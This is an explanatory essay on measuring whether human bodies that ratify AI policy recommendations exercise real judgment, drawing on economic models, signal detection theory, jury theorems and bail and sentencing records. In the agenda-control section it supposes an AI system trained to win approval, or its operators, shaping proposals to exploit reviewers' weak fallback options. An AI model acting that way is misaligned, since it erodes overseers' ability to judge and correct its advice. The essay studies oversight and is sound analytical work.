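# Testing whether human ratification of AI policy recommendations is substantive or a rubber stamp

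## What it means for a human body to ratify an AI recommendation

Ratification is when a person or group with legal authority approves a proposal that someone else has prepared. Cabinets ratify what civil servants draft, and company boards ratify what managers plan. Increasingly, an AI system prepares the proposal, and the humans may only read and sign it. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether they made a real decision, because the signature looks the same however carefully they considered the proposal.

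In a hypothetical housing department that wants fewer regulations, an AI system compares each regulation with the statute behind it. It recommends repealing a rule on the width of stairwells in subsidised flats, on the grounds that the statute does not require the rule and that the cost to builders exceeds the benefit. An official opens a spreadsheet, reads the recommendation and its reasons, and marks "agree". A lawyer edits the repeal notice, which the system also drafted. The secretary, who heads the department, signs it. The stairwell rule is fictional, but the order of steps follows *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), working papers from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for its deregulation system.

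The *ratifying body* is the person or group whose approval a recommendation needs before it takes effect. Legally that is the secretary, but the official and the lawyer can also stop the repeal in practice, so anyone testing the body has to say which of these people they mean. The alternatives to repeal are keeping the rule, cutting part of it or rewriting it. The spreadsheet may not list them all, and the secretary can't turn down an option that isn't presented. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, warns that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the formal sign-off.

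In August 2026, the US National Archives told agencies to keep AI output if they rely on it in decision-making or circulate it to others (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Agencies need not keep unused query results, or commercial software such as ChatGPT that they have not significantly modified. An auditor may therefore later have the recommendation the secretary signed, but not the answers the official discarded or the version of the model that produced them.

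### The power to refuse, the ability to refuse, and judgment

The secretary's power to refuse comes from a statute. Economists call this formal authority. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, set it against real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, and built a model of how the two come apart. A principal holds the right to decide and an agent proposes projects. The principal learns the merits of the projects with probability *p*, the agent with probability *q*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is

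*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qαB* − *g*(*p*),

where *g*(*p*) is what it costs her to find out. Being informed rather than uninformed is thus worth *B*(1 − *qα*) to her. Set *B* at 100. If *q* and *α* are both 0.5, knowing the merits for herself is worth 75. If both are 0.9, it is worth 19. A sensible principal checks a good adviser less, and when she has not checked she "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal, for fear of picking something worse.

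The agents in this model are people with careers and pet projects. An AI system has neither, but *α* can still describe how close its recommendations come to what the department would choose with full knowledge. *α* falls if whoever configured the system wanted more repeals than the secretary does.

The legal power to reject a recommendation means little if using it takes more work than the person can do. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates this with Ming China. After the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister in 1380, no single ruler could work through all the papers from the provinces, so secretaries attached a draft reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve the draft or write another. Approving it took a stroke of the brush, while refusing meant reconstructing the reasoning and composing a new reply. According to the dynastic history that Niu quotes, the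 emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed. That is a chronicler's generalisation, and Niu offers it as a template for a mechanism rather than as proof about AI. Still, the mechanism requires only a draft that is easy to approve and hard to redo, and language models produce many such drafts.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The paper rules out "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A "disagree" column that nobody downstream reads would also be a pseudo-option. Fear can stop operators from using an option that does work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European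 Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's institutions, notes that operators may let a system's output stand because they dread the consequences if they override an output that later proves right.

A secretary with the power, time and staff to review a recommendation may still sign it without reading it, while another with only ten minutes between meetings may find the paragraph that matters most. An outsider can look up the power in a statute and estimate the ability from workloads and staffing, but has to infer whether anyone used judgment, which is what separates a rubber stamp from substantive ratification. A *rubber stamp* is a ratifying body whose approval does not depend on the merits of what it approves. *Substantive ratification* is approval that the body would have withheld or changed if the recommendation had been flawed in ways the body is responsible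 for catching. Both definitions concern what the body would have done with a different recommendation, so a single approval can't establish which of them occurred. The EDPS sets a stricter standard, defining "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of decisions. A body that is ready to refuse flawed recommendations would not meet that standard if every recommendation it received were sound.

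### Deference and the rubber stamp

People routinely approve what good advisers propose, often rightly. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when someone should defer to an AI system that is more reliable than they are. One answer, based on track records, is that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Suppose the system reads statutes correctly 95% of the time and the official 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the system is right about 89% of the time, so an official who overrides it at every disagreement makes the decisions worse.

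Lange still rejects full replacement. The system may not have considered everything the user knows, its success rate may make it look infallible, and a user who drops their own reasons for an unexplained output has nothing left to check it against. Lange would have people defer by default unless one of four grounds applies, all of which could arise over the stairwells. The question may lie outside the area where the system has proved reliable, for example if its testers covered housing law but not fire safety. There may be evidence that the system is unreliable, such as an audit showing that it overlooks cross-references between statutes. A comparably reliable authority, such as the fire service, may disagree. Or the official may know something the system plausibly did not consider, such as a botched evacuation missing from its sources.

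A body that defers in this way will approve most of what it receives, just as a rubber stamp does. Unlike a rubber stamp, it has grounds for relying on this adviser for this kind of question, and it is ready to stop when one of those four things comes to light. By that standard, the uninformed principal of Aghion and Tirole is a rubber stamp. Approving without information can be the best available policy, but she does not judge the project on its merits and would also approve a worse one from the same agent.

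Lange expects few current systems to meet this standard, and says that even narrow medical-imaging tools that have been through rigorous clinical validation fall just short. An AI adviser on housing policy will seldom have comparable validation, because nobody has assessed the repeals it recommended earlier. A department that says it defers to such a system should at least be able to point to the system's record on work that people can check, such as reading statutes.

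The forum post *rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a "powerless" rubber stamp from a "powerful" one, whose possible refusal keeps the agent from proposing anything the principal would dislike. The powerful kind would refuse a bad proposal, so its approval does depend on the merits and "rubber stamp" is not really the right name for it. The threat of refusal may also have less effect on an AI system than on a civil servant who remembers last year's refusal, because the system changes only if its developers or operators feed refusals back into its training or instructions.

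### Terms for measuring ratification

Suppose the system recommends 200 repeals in a year, and the body rejects 8 and changes 12 before approving them. A clerk could calculate two rates from the files. The *overturn rate*, the share of recommendations that the body rejects or replaces, is 4%. The *amendment rate*, the share that it changes before approving, is 6%.

The next three measures require knowing which recommendations were flawed. Suppose a panel of experts finds 20 of the 200 flawed, and the body had rejected 3 of those and corrected 2. Its *detection rate*, the share of flawed recommendations that it rejects or corrects, is 25%. It also rejected 5 of the 180 sound repeals, so its *false-rejection rate*, the share of sound recommendations that it rejects, is just under 3%. *Added value* is the improvement in outcomes from having the body decide, compared with adopting every recommendation.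 If rejecting a sound repeal does as much harm as adopting a flawed one, the five sound repeals it rejected offset the five flawed ones it stopped or corrected, and its added value is zero, not counting salaries.

A detection rate also means little without a description of the flaws. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's skill. For example, a body might catch every misnumbered statute but miss every statute the system left out.

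The *influence of the recommendation* is how much the decision changes when the recommendation changes and the case stays the same. In the stairwell example, this means asking whether the secretary would have kept the rule if the system had recommended keeping it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequately checking it against other evidence. Strong influence does not prove automation bias, because a body that defers for good reasons also changes its decisions when the recommendation changes.

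An *independent first judgment* is a view the approver records before seeing the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the known remedies for weak oversight, along with written reasons for both agreement and disagreement, and audits of a sample of agreements. *Independent information* is evidence about the proposal from a source other than the system that made it, such as a letter from the fire service. A *planted flaw* is an error that a tester puts into a recommendation to see whether the body catches it.

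### How policy recommendations differ from case recommendations

Much of the research on people and AI advice concerns individual cases, such as a judge deciding bail for one defendant with a risk score available, or a radiologist reading one scan. Recommendations in these cases apply existing standards to one person or file, while a policy recommendation proposes the standard itself.

Policy recommendations are usually few. A board that sets interest rates may meet eight times a year, while a bail judge may see hundreds of defendants. Suppose a department considers 20 repeals a year and two are flawed. A body that catches half of all flaws will miss both in one year out of four, and its record for that year will look the same as a rubber stamp's. Analysts then have to pool several years, during which both the members and the AI system change, or else plant flaws. Bulk deregulation is an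 exception, since a system that works through a whole code clause by clause can produce thousands of recommendations. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, requiring a human to clear each output degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

Policy recommendations are also slow to show results. Whether a released defendant appears in court is usually known within months, but it might take decades to learn whether narrower stairwells lead to more deaths, and by then alarms and building materials will have changed as well. The value that the human body adds is therefore largely impractical to measure. A test can still check whether the recommendation contained an error that the body could have found on the day it signed.

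Policy questions often have no single right answer, which makes the standard research measures a poor fit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. The measures assume that the researcher knows which advice was correct, and 20 of the studies used novices. In the stairwell case, lawyers can mostly settle whether the statute requires the rule, but no expert panel can settle how to weigh safety against rent. A tester can use a detection rate for the legal question, but for the trade-off has to fall back on how much the recommendation influenced the body and what reasons the body gives.

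Even the AI's influence on a decision can be a misleading measure when the approver already wanted the outcome. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work on how agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. A secretary who took office to cut regulation might have repealed the stairwell rule anyway, so the system's influence would be close to zero. For the same reason, the secretary might never notice that the system had misread the statute.

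Finally, groups usually make policy. Aghion and Tirole list having several superiors among the things that weaken real control, because each superior gets only part of the benefit of stepping in. If the 19 units from the earlier example are split equally among five board members, knowing the merits is worth 3.8 to each, but each must still put in the full effort to learn them. Group votes are also harder to interpret. A unanimous vote may rest on one member's careful reading and four colleagues' trust in it. That can be substantive ratification by the board, even though four of its members checked nothing. The score therefore applies to the board as a whole, and identifying which members checked the recommendation requires an independent first judgment from each. Experiments on people who decide alone apply only partly to such boards.

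### Why it matters in 2026, and where the evidence lies

Governments have recently promised human control over AI, which assumes that someone can tell whether humans have it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The first of the four guardrails in his proposed "Manchester Compact", set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Government use of AI is spreading before anyone has agreed on a test of human control. An official told Will that federal AI deals had more than 3.4 million users across the US government in May. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*,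 Newhouse (2026) reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

Evidence on whether ratifying bodies exercise judgment is scattered. There are theoretical limits to what an approval rate can reveal. Courts and agencies keep decision records, central banks have long had boards vote on staff advice, and reporters and litigants have uncovered documents on AI-assisted rule-making. Some experimenters randomly change a recommendation to see whether decisions change with it, and others plant flaws to see whether approvers catch them. Other researchers analyze minutes and transcripts or study what information approvers see, and judges have ruled on whether a human's involvement was real. Much of this material concerns single cases or human advisers, so it applies only indirectly to AI policy advice.

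## Why an approval rate cannot by itself reveal a rubber stamp

A ratifying body's approval rate is easy to calculate, but it cannot by itself show whether the body is a rubber stamp. A body that approves 99.5% of an AI system's recommendations may be signing whatever it receives, or it may be reviewing very good recommendations carefully. A lower rate doesn't prove careful review either, because a body that rejects one recommendation in twenty may be choosing them at random.

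Suppose for simplicity that the body can only accept or reject. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-rejection rate. Then

overturn rate = *qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

The first term counts the flawed recommendations that the body rejects, and the second counts the sound ones it rejects. The files show only the sum. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are flawed, and three bodies each review all of them. Body A approves everything. Body B catches 80% of the flawed recommendations and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. Body C rejects 5.9% at random.

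| Body | Flawed ones rejected (of 50) | Sound ones rejected (of 950) | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 40 | 19 | 5.9% |
| C | about 3 | about 56 | 5.9% |

B and C have the same overturn rate, though C's decisions have nothing to do with the merits. Knowing that exactly 5% of the recommendations were flawed wouldn't help much. An overturn rate of 5.9% would still be compatible with any detection rate from zero to 100%, if the false-rejection rate fell correspondingly from 6.2% to 0.9%.

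If the AI system improves so that only 5 of the 1,000 recommendations are flawed, Body B's overturn rate falls to about 2.4%, even though B works exactly as before. It catches 4 of the 5 flawed recommendations and wrongly rejects about 20 of the 995 sound ones. An auditor who tracked the rate might conclude that B had become lax. B's members might also start to doubt themselves, since five out of six of their rejections are now mistakes.

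The rate is somewhat useful to someone who knows roughly how many recommendations were flawed. A body can't catch more flawed recommendations than it rejects, so its detection rate is at most the overturn rate divided by *q*. If an audit finds that 5% of recommendations were flawed and the body rejected 1%, it caught at most a fifth of them. Body A, which rejected nothing, caught none. A low overturn rate can therefore be strong evidence that a body misses flaws, but a high one is only weak evidence that it catches them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes checking rejection and correction rates, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily indicate good oversight and also asks for reviews of individual cases. If a regulator required officials to overturn at least 5% of recommendations, the easiest way to comply would be to behave like Body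 C.

### Telling flawed from sound, and readiness to reject

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, separates two things that an overturn rate mixes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check other models' recommendations, explains them plainly. Sensitivity is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion is where the overseer draws the line between them. If *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, then

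sensitivity = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*), and criterion = −½[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)].

Body B has a sensitivity of 2.9. Body C rejects flawed and sound recommendations at the same rate, so its sensitivity is zero. Body A has no score because *z*(0) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. Body A never refused anything, but the correction gives it a misleading sensitivity of about 0.9 because it saw far more sound recommendations than flawed ones. Raw counts are safer here. The same paper warns that a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion, since a body could detect every flaw by rejecting everything.

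Changes in an approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in *Habituation at the Gate*. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% overall and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, with the remaining reviews being comments without a verdict. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. They also wrote 22% fewer line-by-line comments on the agents' code between their first reviews and their last. Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, meaning that reviewers checked less carefully after a run of good experiences.

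They had no measure of whether the code had improved, and they acknowledge that if it had, rising approval would be rational. Either *q* or *d* may have fallen. The drop in comments doesn't show which, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent can reasonably spend less time on its work.

### Trust in the adviser and the motive to check

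Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how this can happen without anyone being lazy or biased. A principal who has not learned the merits of the projects accepts the agent's favourite, which is worth a fraction *α* of what her own favourite would be worth (*B*). Her alternatives are worse. Doing nothing gains her nothing, and choosing blindly is risky because the projects look alike beforehand and at least one would be very bad for her.

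Before that, she has to choose how hard to look. Write *E* for her chance of learning the merits and *e* for the agent's, as the paper does, since *q* now stands for the share of flawed recommendations. She increases her effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*),

where *g*′ is the cost of a little more effort. The left side shrinks as the agent's interests move closer to hers and as he becomes better informed. Let *B* be 100 and the total cost of her effort 50*E*², which makes her best choice *E* = 1 − *αe*. If *α* and *e* are both 0.5, she is informed 75% of the time. If both are 0.9, she is informed 19% of the time.

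In a special case that the paper describes, *α* is the chance that the agent's favourite project is also hers. From her point of view, a share 1 − *α* of his proposals is flawed. She detects a share *E* of these and never rejects a sound proposal, so her overturn rate is *E*(1 − *α*), which is 37.5% with the first adviser and 1.9% with the second. The second adviser makes a fifth as many flawed proposals, but she overturns only a twentieth as many because she also checks less carefully. The flawed proposals she misses therefore fall only from 12.5% to 8.1% of the total. An outsider would be wrong to attribute the whole decline in overturns either to better advice or to neglect.

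With human agents, rubber-stamping has a benefit that partly makes up for the loss of control. An agent who expects his boss to interfere has less reason to develop proposals, so a boss who checks less gets more initiative. An AI system does not put in less effort when officials overrule it, so a department that stops checking its recommendations gives up control without getting extra effort.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole give an exception. If one of the projects that the agent might favour would harm the principal, and he can prove that his proposal is a different one, she can refuse to sign until he does. She then learns the fact she most needs without investigating anything herself. A secretary who can't assess a repeal could similarly insist on verifiable evidence that it breaches no fire-safety law. This works only if the evidence can be checked, so a fluent assurance from the system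 that produced the recommendation would not be enough.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an organisation with a human employee and an AI system. The employee has to work to learn the options, while the AI learns them without effort but only some of the time. Even when the employee has the final say, they put in less effort as the AI improves, because the AI is a better fallback, and this can leave the organisation worse off. In one version of their example, an employee working alone always finds out the facts, and the resulting choice is worth 80 out of 100 to the organisation. With an AI that finds the best option half the time, the employee looks only half the time. Sometimes neither finds anything, and the organisation's average payoff drops to 65. The AI would have to succeed at least 80%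 of the time for the organisation to gain from it. An organisation might therefore prefer a less reliable AI to keep its employee alert.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against what they personally gain from catching an error. The expected gain shrinks as errors get rarer. With the paper's illustrative payoffs and one plausible worker, the best choice is to catch about 58% of errors when the AI is right 65% of the time, and 44% when it is right 80% of the time. Above roughly 94% accuracy, the worker does best by not checking at all. The worker's best choice can hurt the employer, who may lose more from an uncaught error, even though nobody in the model has automation bias or misjudges how reliable the AI is.

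Nobody has fitted these models to a body that ratifies AI policy advice. Still, when approvals rise after a department installs a better system, the cause could be better recommendations, weaker checking or both, and the models give reason to expect both.

### Considered votes on a controlled agenda

Even when the people voting are fully informed, an approval rate cannot by itself reveal a rubber stamp. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses referendums on local spending in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, spending goes to a level that the law has fixed in advance. Nobody else may put a rival budget to the vote, so the official can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

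The same logic applies to a board that votes on a single number. Say the status quo is 0, the median member's ideal is 4 and the proposer's ideal is 10. Each member prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own ideal. The median member likes 8 exactly as much as 0, since both are 4 away from what she wants, so she will vote for anything in between. Every member who wants more than she does will vote the same way. A proposer who knows this offers just under 8, and the proposal passes. (In the paper an indifferent voter says yes, so 8 itself would pass.)

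Every member may have read every page and voted on the merits, and the board would have rejected a proposal of 9. This is substantive ratification by the definition used here, but because the proposer never submits a 9, the board's overturn rate is zero, the same as Body A's. The members also end up with nearly twice what the median member wanted. A long run of agreement between a board and its advisers, such as that at the Reserve Bank of Australia, could come as easily from advisers who know what the board will accept as from a board that doesn't examine their advice.

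The most a proposer can get approved depends on what happens if the board refuses. If the status quo is 2, the board will approve at most about 6, and if it is 3, about 5. Once the status quo reaches 4, a majority will reject any increase. A bad fallback therefore strengthens whoever writes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal warned that "zero-base" budgeting, which would make agencies justify their whole budgets afresh, could backfire because legislators who can't let an essential programme fall to zero have to accept what the agency offers. An AI system that drafts the only workable text shortly before a legal deadline would give its operators similar leverage.

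Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a way to detect this kind of power from outside. In Oregon, each school district's fallback budget depended on what the district had spent in 1916. If voters got what they wanted, this accident of history should not affect current spending. If superintendents were exploiting the fallback, districts with a low 1916 base should end up with higher budgets. Comparing budgets across districts could therefore distinguish the two cases, which vote results alone could not do.

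An AI system may not have an ideal of 10, though the people who configure it might. A system that its developers trained purely to win approval would do better to propose 4, where refusal is least likely. A system that proposes 8 and one that proposes 4 could both get every proposal approved. If members were free to amend proposals, the amendment rate would help to distinguish the two systems, because a majority would cut 8 to 4 and leave 4 unchanged. A rival proposal would also help to distinguish them. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on earlier economic work that found that competition between advocates limits how selective each can be with information.

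### Why a larger board may add little

People often trust a board's approval more than a single official's, because nine members seem less likely to miss a flaw and a unanimous vote seems to count as nine separate approvals. The classical support for this view is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member is right more than half the time and their votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 70% of the time, the majority of a five-member board is right 84% of the time, and the majority of a twenty-five-member board is right 98% of the time.

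Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, model jurors who learn about the truth only through a shared body of evidence. That evidence may be misleading, meaning that even an ideal reader would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adding jurors averages out their errors in reading the evidence but cannot correct for misleading evidence, so the chance of a correct majority never exceeds the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

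Suppose a board's only source is an AI system's report that supports the correct answer 90% of the time, and each member independently reads it as an ideal reader would 70% of the time. One member alone is right 66% of the time, a majority of five 77%, and a majority of twenty-five 89%. No board, however large, is right more than 90% of the time. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, a unanimous vote of five would justify 89% confidence, and a unanimous vote of ten million would justify only 90%. Five unanimous members would justify about 96% if each were still right 66% of the time but had separate evidence.

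Extra members can therefore help catch flaws that a careful reader could find in the report, such as a misquoted statute or an addition error. They can't help catch the omission of a fire study unless one of them has independent information. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared assumptions about the economy and had all seen apparently safe bank balance sheets. They could all have made the same mistake without ever speaking to one another. According to *Jury theorems*, the thesis that huge groups are infallible fails in almost all real applications.

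Statisticians can express the loss as a number of independent votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. A common formula, which *SynthAVE* (2026) uses for panels of AI judges, is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine members with a correlation of 0.3 amount to 2.6 independent votes, and adding more members at the same correlation cannot raise the total above about 3.3.

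Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for boards that review AI advice. Recent studies have measured it for AI judges, which is relevant because a department might ask several AI systems to check one another's recommendations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models were worth little more than two independent votes, though it suggests that this shortfall is specific to such models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that unanimous agreement among ten models provided about as much evidence as agreement among three and a half independent ones. Using models from different companies reduces the correlation but doesn't eliminate it. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

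### What would identify judgment

Someone who knows which recommendations were flawed can calculate *d* and *f* separately and tell Body B from Body C. Experts can identify flawed recommendations by re-examining old files, or testers can plant flaws themselves. The experts should grade a sample of both approved and rejected recommendations without knowing what the body decided, because its decisions may influence their grades.

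Some experiments measure the influence of a recommendation by varying it at random while holding the case fixed. If the ratifying body's decision never changes, the body is not simply copying the AI. A decision that always changes with the recommendation may be a rubber stamp, but the body may also have good reasons to defer. Distinguishing the two requires varying the quality of the recommendation as well as its direction.

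Asking approvers for their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation shows what they would have done without it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) looked only at cases in which a person's initial decision differed from the AI's, and compared how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right and when it was wrong. Suppose an official initially disagrees with the system 30 times, and the system turns out to be right in 20 of those cases. An official who switches in 18 of the 20 and in 9 of the other 10 switches 90% of the time whether or not the system is right. One who switches in 18 of the 20 but only 2 of the other 10 is using judgment. A view given after seeing the recommendation would be less useful. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that once people have seen a recommendation, they no longer assess the task separately from the advice, and that whether the two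 match affects how much evidence they demand.

This comparison also depends on knowing who was right, and waiting to see how policies turn out cannot fully settle that, because outcomes appear only for the option the body chose. Body B approved 941 of its 1,000 recommendations, including 10 flawed ones. Suppose all 10 eventually fail in public. Suppose also that a Body D received only 10 flawed recommendations in 1,000, approved all 10, and rejected 59 sound ones. Both records would show 59 rejections and 10 failures among 941 approvals. B caught 80% of the flawed recommendations it received and D caught none, but the only evidence of this difference is in the 59 recommendations that each body rejected, whose outcomes nobody observed.

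A department can fill part of this gap by testing a random selection of rejected proposals on a small scale. For instance, it could allow narrower stairwells in one city and compare that city with others. Many policies can't be tested this way. A central bank, for example, can't set two interest rates for the same economy at the same time. Even when a policy is approved, no one sees what would have happened without it. If a fire kills people in a building with narrow stairs, investigators may struggle to establish whether wider stairs would have saved them, and even a sound recommendation can end badly.

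## Decision records from courts and public agencies

Officials in courts and public agencies have used scoring tools for decades, and the files record thousands of decisions in which a person followed or rejected a machine's recommendation. Most of these tools are simple compared with the AI systems of 2026. They add up points for facts such as a pending criminal case and report a score or a label, with no written argument to examine. Each score also concerns one defendant, family or jobseeker, while a policy recommendation affects everyone. But the officials were making real decisions, and in a few places a new law or a software fault lets researchers do more than count rejections.

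| Place and tool | What the tool advised on | Period | Share that officials rejected or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, pretrial score | Release without money bail | 2011–2013 | Roughly half |
| Virginia, sentencing score | Alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders | From the early 2000s | More than half |
| Allegheny County, child-welfare score | Investigating a family flagged as high risk | 2016–2017 | 34% |
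| Spain, VioGén | Risk to victims of domestic violence | 2014 and 2024 | About 5% |
| Catalonia, RisCanvi | Prisoners' risk of reoffending | From about 2010 | Reportedly about 3% |
| Poland, jobseeker profiles | Help for unemployed people | 2014–2019 | Reportedly under 1% |

The Catalan and Polish figures are secondhand. American judges have the highest overturn rates and Polish clerks the lowest, but studies of how well American judges use their discretion give less reason to trust them than the overturn rates alone would.

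### How a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the 12-question checklist that the state's court staff used from March 2011. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a conviction for escaping from custody added three. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of booking, an officer phoned a judge and described the case, sometimes mentioning the risk level. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail.

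In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scoring stayed the same, so Albright (2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants.

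Judges therefore still demanded money in slightly more than half of the cases where the law advised against it. To reject the advice, they only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. The recommendation had raised the number of lenient decisions by about half, but an auditor who saw only the overturn rate might conclude that it hardly mattered.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which could explain part of that rise. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just either side of the cut-offs between risk levels. Before the law, the rate of release without money bail was 6.5 percentage points higher for defendants who scored 13 than for those who scored 14. After it, the gap was 12.7 points. The increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14. At the lower cut-off, between low and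 moderate risk, the recommendation was the same on both sides, and the gap widened by only 2 points, to 9.9. That suggests judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation itself at 30% to 40% for defendants near the upper cut-off.

The law also increased lenient decisions by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a judge hardly needs a score to see that such people are low risk.

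Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less damaging for the judge. People can see when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have behaved. Suppose that money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and that the harm to the judge's reputation is 2 units for jailing someone and 10 for a release that goes wrong. The judge will then require money bail from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10% (0.5 × 2 ÷ 10). If sharing the blame with the legislature reduces the harm from a bad release to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge would now release a defendant with a 15% risk without requiring money, even though the judge's opinion of that defendant hasn't changed.

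The figures fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may have been respecting the legislature's stated wishes rather than avoiding blame. On either explanation, approvals rose without anyone learning anything new about the cases. A minister who can tell critics that the AI system recommended a repeal could likewise become more willing to approve it, although a software product may offer less protection from blame than the Kentucky advice, which had the legislature's backing. Albright also cites a study of US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. That case is less clear because the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

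The effect in Kentucky did not last. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who reviewed the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, report that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits and varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright's data cover only the first two years after the law. These judges drifted away from the advice, unlike the reviewers of AI-written code in Yu and colleagues' study, who drifted towards approval. A test of a tool's influence in its first year may therefore be a poor guide to its influence in its fifth. Kentucky stopped using this checklist in July 2013.

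### Judges with other aims in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. If a nonviolent offender scores below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommend an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with otherwise similar people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they gave alternatives to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool advised them.

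The state had hoped to jail fewer people without raising crime. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges' treatment of young defendants explains much of this. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4.

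Whether the judges were wrong to spare young defendants depends on what sentencing is for. An evaluator who counts only reoffending would record these overrides as mistakes, while one who thinks punishment should reflect blame would call them corrections. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) say the pattern suggests that the judges had other objectives. Policy advice raises the same difficulty more often. With the stairwell rule, for example, officials have to weigh safety against rent.

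Other overrides are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, although Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of growth statewide. Making judges follow every recommendation would not have removed the disparity, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Simulations suggested that it might even have widened the gap slightly.

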